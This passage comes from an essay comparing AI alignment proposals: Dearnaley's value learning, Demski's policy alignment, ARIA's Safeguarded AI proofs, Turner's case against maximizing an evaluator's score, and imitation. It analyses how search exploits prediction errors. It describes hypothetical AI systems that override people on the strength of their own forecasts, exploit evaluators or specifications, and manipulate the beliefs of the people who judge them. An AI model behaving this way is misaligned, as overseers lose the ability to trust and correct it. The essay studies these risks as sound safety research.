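In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, Roger Dearnaley argues that these worries are exaggerated because a capable agent would know about the optimizer's curse. An AI that is good at science has to get its statistics right, which includes accounting for the curse, and when it can only guess at a prior, it should lean towards the hypothesis that makes its plan look worst. In his view, an AI that could not do this would be bad at science and therefore less dangerous.

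In one of Dearnaley's examples, with a figure adjusted, an agent chooses between two options. Option A is certain to be worth 1. Option B has a 1% chance of being worth −1 billion and a 99% chance of being worth about 10.1 million, just enough to give it an average of 2. An agent that maximizes the average picks B. But if the probability of disaster is even 0.000000001 above 0.01, A is better. A sensible agent would take A and look for an easy, safe way to learn more about B.

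As a rough recipe, Dearnaley suggests choosing by a lower confidence bound that gets stricter as the number of options grows. With half a million possible goals, the agent would use a 99.9999% bound. It would then stay close to situations it understands, consult people often, and do research before trying anything new. Dearnaley has also suggested a simpler rule, subtracting five standard deviations from every estimate. If errors are normally distributed, this is enough to offset the error in all but one in 3.5 million estimates, but a search through a billion plans would still include about 290 with larger errors.

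The *AISC team report* on Bayesian answers to Goodhart's law also recommends the Bayesian correction described earlier, which removes the optimizer's curse if the prior is right.

Dearnaley's reply deals well with cases where the AI knows it is uncertain about T. To cover mistakes in T itself, Dearnaley would have the AI consider many hypotheses about what its designers meant and about when people are wrong. This helps if one of the hypotheses is correct and human feedback can identify it, but being good at science does not guarantee either condition. Experiments can reveal a scientist's mistakes about chemistry, but no instrument measures V, so an AI could be excellent at chemistry and still be confidently wrong about what people value.

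### Judging actions by people's own beliefs

Abram Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018) argues that an AI could act against people's wishes even if it knew their utility function exactly, because it would still use its own beliefs about the effects of its actions. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if it succeeds and −20 if it fails, and there is no time to test it. The AI gives it a 95% chance of success, and people give it 20%. The AI calculates an expected value of 8.5 and goes ahead, even though people calculate −14 and would want it to stop.

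Demski's alternative, which he first called policy approval, is for the AI to take the action a with the highest value of

sum over outcomes s of P(s if the AI takes a) × U(s),

where both the probabilities P and the utilities U are the person's own. In the example, the AI would drop the plan. This also avoids a problem in learning values from behaviour. Someone who takes precautions against a danger may believe it has a 1% chance of costing 100 or a 10% chance of costing 10. The expected cost is 1 either way, so their choices may not reveal which they believe. The AI does not need to know, because only the product matters.

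Demski raises several objections to the idea himself. Human beliefs are often poor, but people can come to trust a reliable method of learning, which the AI could then use on their behalf. The AI also needs beliefs of its own to estimate human beliefs, but it goes wrong only if it misjudges what people believe or want. A policy may also be too complicated for people to have any view of it. Demski suggests describing policies in a compact form, but admits this answer is not entirely satisfactory.

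A reader objected that an AI that knew the winning lottery numbers ought to buy the ticket, whatever its owner thought. Demski replied that an owner with good reason to trust the AI about lotteries would approve, and that an owner without one should not want it to buy tickets. The same reader raised the harder problem that if the AI explains a plan and people accept it, the AI has changed the beliefs it is supposed to be judged by, and it could do this by manipulating people.

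Policy alignment prevents errors in an AI's own forecasts from leading it to override people. But a wide search for the policy that people's beliefs favour most tends to find policies that people are too optimistic about. The second condition therefore still applies, both to human beliefs and to the AI's estimate of them.

### Proofs about an explicit world model

Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), uses proofs instead of best estimates. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a platform for writing formal world models and safety specifications, and for checking proof certificates. Researchers write a mathematical model of how the relevant part of the world can behave and a specification of what counts as safe. A policy passes if a proof shows that it meets the specification in every case the model allows.

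The model is meant to "soundly over approximate" the world, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. If it does, any policy that is safe in every case the model allows is also safe in reality. This holds no matter how many policies an optimizer searches, as does the bound based on the most cautious plausible theory.

The model must therefore include everything that matters. Say a model of a railway allows stopping distances of 500 to 900 metres, and a train must stop before a junction. A search for the fastest safe timetable will favour a policy that starts braking 900 metres away. If wet leaves can stretch the stopping distance to 1,000 metres, that policy will cause a crash, while a slower one with more margin might not. Widening the range to 5,000 metres would make the proof more trustworthy, but the trains would be very slow. The specification also has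 to capture what people mean by safe, since a search will exploit any gap in it.

The aims of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme have changed since it began. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Nora Ammann writes that the first version, from early 2024, aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields. The programme, backed by £59 million, now plans to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical software and the physical systems that depend on it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit for this work. One of the thesis's guiding questions is how to extend the range of systems that people can formally model.

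ARIA is also funding teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles. The teams must state each proof's assumptions and the kinds of attack it covers. Software is a sensible place to start, because a program follows known rules and a complete model of it is much easier to write than one of a hospital. But a proof that a program never outputs a secret key does not rule out an attacker working out the key from the chip's power use, unless the model includes power use.

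### Turner's case against maximizing an evaluator's score

Most of the proposals above have one part that suggests plans and another that scores them. In a series of essays in 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that this design creates a problem that AI does not otherwise need to have. The argument has five steps:

1. People cannot build an evaluator that scores every possible plan correctly, so some bad plans will get extremely high scores.
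2. An agent whose goal is a high score prefers those plans to good plans with lower scores.
3. A more capable agent considers more plans and understands the evaluator better, so it is more likely to find them.
4. The agent therefore fails even if training gives it exactly the intended goal, because that goal is a high score and not the thing the score is supposed to measure.
5. An agent that values the thing itself gains nothing by fooling itself, so it has no reason to look for errors in its own judgement.

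Turner concludes that developers should stop trying to build an evaluator that nothing can fool and should instead train agents to hold the right values. Because the argument is about what a trained agent wants, it does not rule out using scores as rewards during training. An agent rewarded for collecting diamonds may come to value diamonds rather than the reward.

To illustrate the difference, Turner imagines two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. At first both study. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother's ratings also depend on irrelevant things, such as her crush on the gym teacher, and he starts spending time near the teacher. If he became superintelligent, he might find an argument that would persuade her to give him any rating at all. The second child may make mistakes about how to work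 hard, but such an argument would not help him do it.

Turner is about 95% confident in a version of the first premise, that nobody will train an evaluator secure against an agent of similar intelligence. The exception is an evaluator that gives credit only to a short list of plans people have written out. Such an evaluator is hard to fool, but the agent then can't find a plan nobody had thought of.

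The fifth premise has attracted the most criticism. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued that the problem remains but is harder to see. An AI that values diamonds but understands the concept differently from its programmer may fill factories with something the programmer would not call a diamond. The AI would think it had found a clever way to make diamonds, even though the programmer would think it had exploited a loophole. Another critic gave the example of an AI that saves energy by allowing a few impurities. As it searches for efficiency, it keeps testing the limits of its concept of a diamond, just as a search for high scores tests an evaluator.

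Other critics doubted that a powerful AI could do without a strong search over plans. One said there is no known safe substitute for comparing plans against some measure of value. Wei Dai argued that an AI that limited its search might lose in competition with one that did not. He also pointed out that people still talk themselves into destructive ideologies, even though they have real values and consider few plans. An AI as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as a society does.

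Turner replies that the second kind of agent would avoid the dangerous search. A reflective agent can predict where its own thinking will lead, so it would foresee that searching every possible plan for the one it rates highest would turn up plans that fool it. It would avoid that search for the same reason it avoids other bad plans. Turner reports considering about three plans in most planning sessions. If one plan in a million is misleading, as in the hindsight example, considering three carries almost no risk.

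Turner accepts that such an agent can still fool itself by accident. For example, someone who wants a golden laptop may decide that buying it would help the economy. Turner claims only that the agent is not trying to be fooled, so its errors should be ordinary ones, not the worst possible.

That reply is persuasive about errors that the agent can foresee. It assumes that good plans are fairly common among those the agent thinks of, as a quantilizer does, and that the agent correctly predicts which lines of thought are unsafe. It does not answer Byrnes's objection, because a reflective agent protects the values it has, whether or not its programmers intended them. Turner responds that values need not match exactly. A lover of pink diamonds and a lover of white ones would both make diamonds, and people care about their relatives imperfectly without ruining their relatives' lives. This may also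 be true of trained AI systems, but the examples do not show how different an AI's values could be before the results became bad.

### Imitation and advice

Some uses of prediction need much weaker guarantees of accuracy. A model that imitates a person predicts what the person would do next and does it. It doesn't compare possible actions, so it doesn't favour the ones it is most wrong about, and average accuracy becomes a useful guarantee. If the model has all the information the person had, the earlier bound for imitating successful answers applies to any event. An excess log loss of 0.0002 nats per task then changes the event's probability by at most one percentage point from what it would be if the person had acted.

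This bound is reassuring for everyday work but not for disasters. If the person would cause a disaster one time in a million, the bound still allows the imitator to cause one about 1% of the time. Imitation also fails in the ways described earlier when the person knew something the model does not.

Imitation's main weakness is that it only matches human performance, so developers have a reason to add optimization. They may use best-of-n sampling, train the model again on its most successful attempts, or ask it to imitate someone who gets extraordinary results. Each of these makes performance depend on the model's accuracy in rarer cases.

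A predictor can also simply inform people, as a weather service does. Its errors do limited damage if people weigh its forecasts against other evidence and consider only a few options. But a finance minister who uses a model to search through 10,000 possible tax systems and adopts the one with the best forecast has the same problem as an automated planner. A drug company that uses a model to search through 10,000 molecules tests the ones with the best forecasts in a laboratory before anyone takes them, so an overrated molecule mostly wastes money.

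The predictor itself can also be optimized. If customers keep the adviser whose forecasts they like best, or developers train an adviser on customers' ratings, they select for forecasts that please people. Hudson's intensive-care example shows a similar risk when developers select forecasts by how accurate they turn out to be after people have acted on them.

### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | What it predicts | What searches | Conditions it needs | Do its proponents state the need? | Their reply |
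|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning a predictor | What observations would follow others | Nothing directly, though demanding conditions also select | The right question, accuracy in unusual cases, affordable conditioning | Yes, with a warning against direct planning | Choose conditions that point to human authors |
| Approval-directed agent | The overseer's rating of each action | The agent, over actions | All four | In part: the overseer may not foresee good results | The agent may waste some of its ability, which experiments can fix |
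| Approval in hindsight | Which action people will later consider best | The agent, or the model as it answers | All four | It presents accurate prediction as sufficient | There is no reward function to exploit |
| Value learning | How well each plan satisfies human values | The agent, over plans | All four | Yes: Dearnaley requires correct statistics | A good scientist would correct for the curse |
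| Policy alignment | What people would expect from each of the AI's policies | The AI, over policies | All four, with people's beliefs also accurate | Yes, in a list of objections | People can endorse reliable ways of learning |
| Safeguarded AI | Everything that could happen under a policy | Any optimizer, over policies | The right specification, a model that omits nothing important, affordable proofs, a policy that can pass | Yes: each proof states its assumptions | Allow for more than can really happen |
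| Agent with its own values (Turner) | The results of the few plans it considers | The agent, within limits it sets | The right values, accuracy on those plans, good plans among them | In part: values matter but need not be perfect | A reflective agent avoids searches that would fool it |
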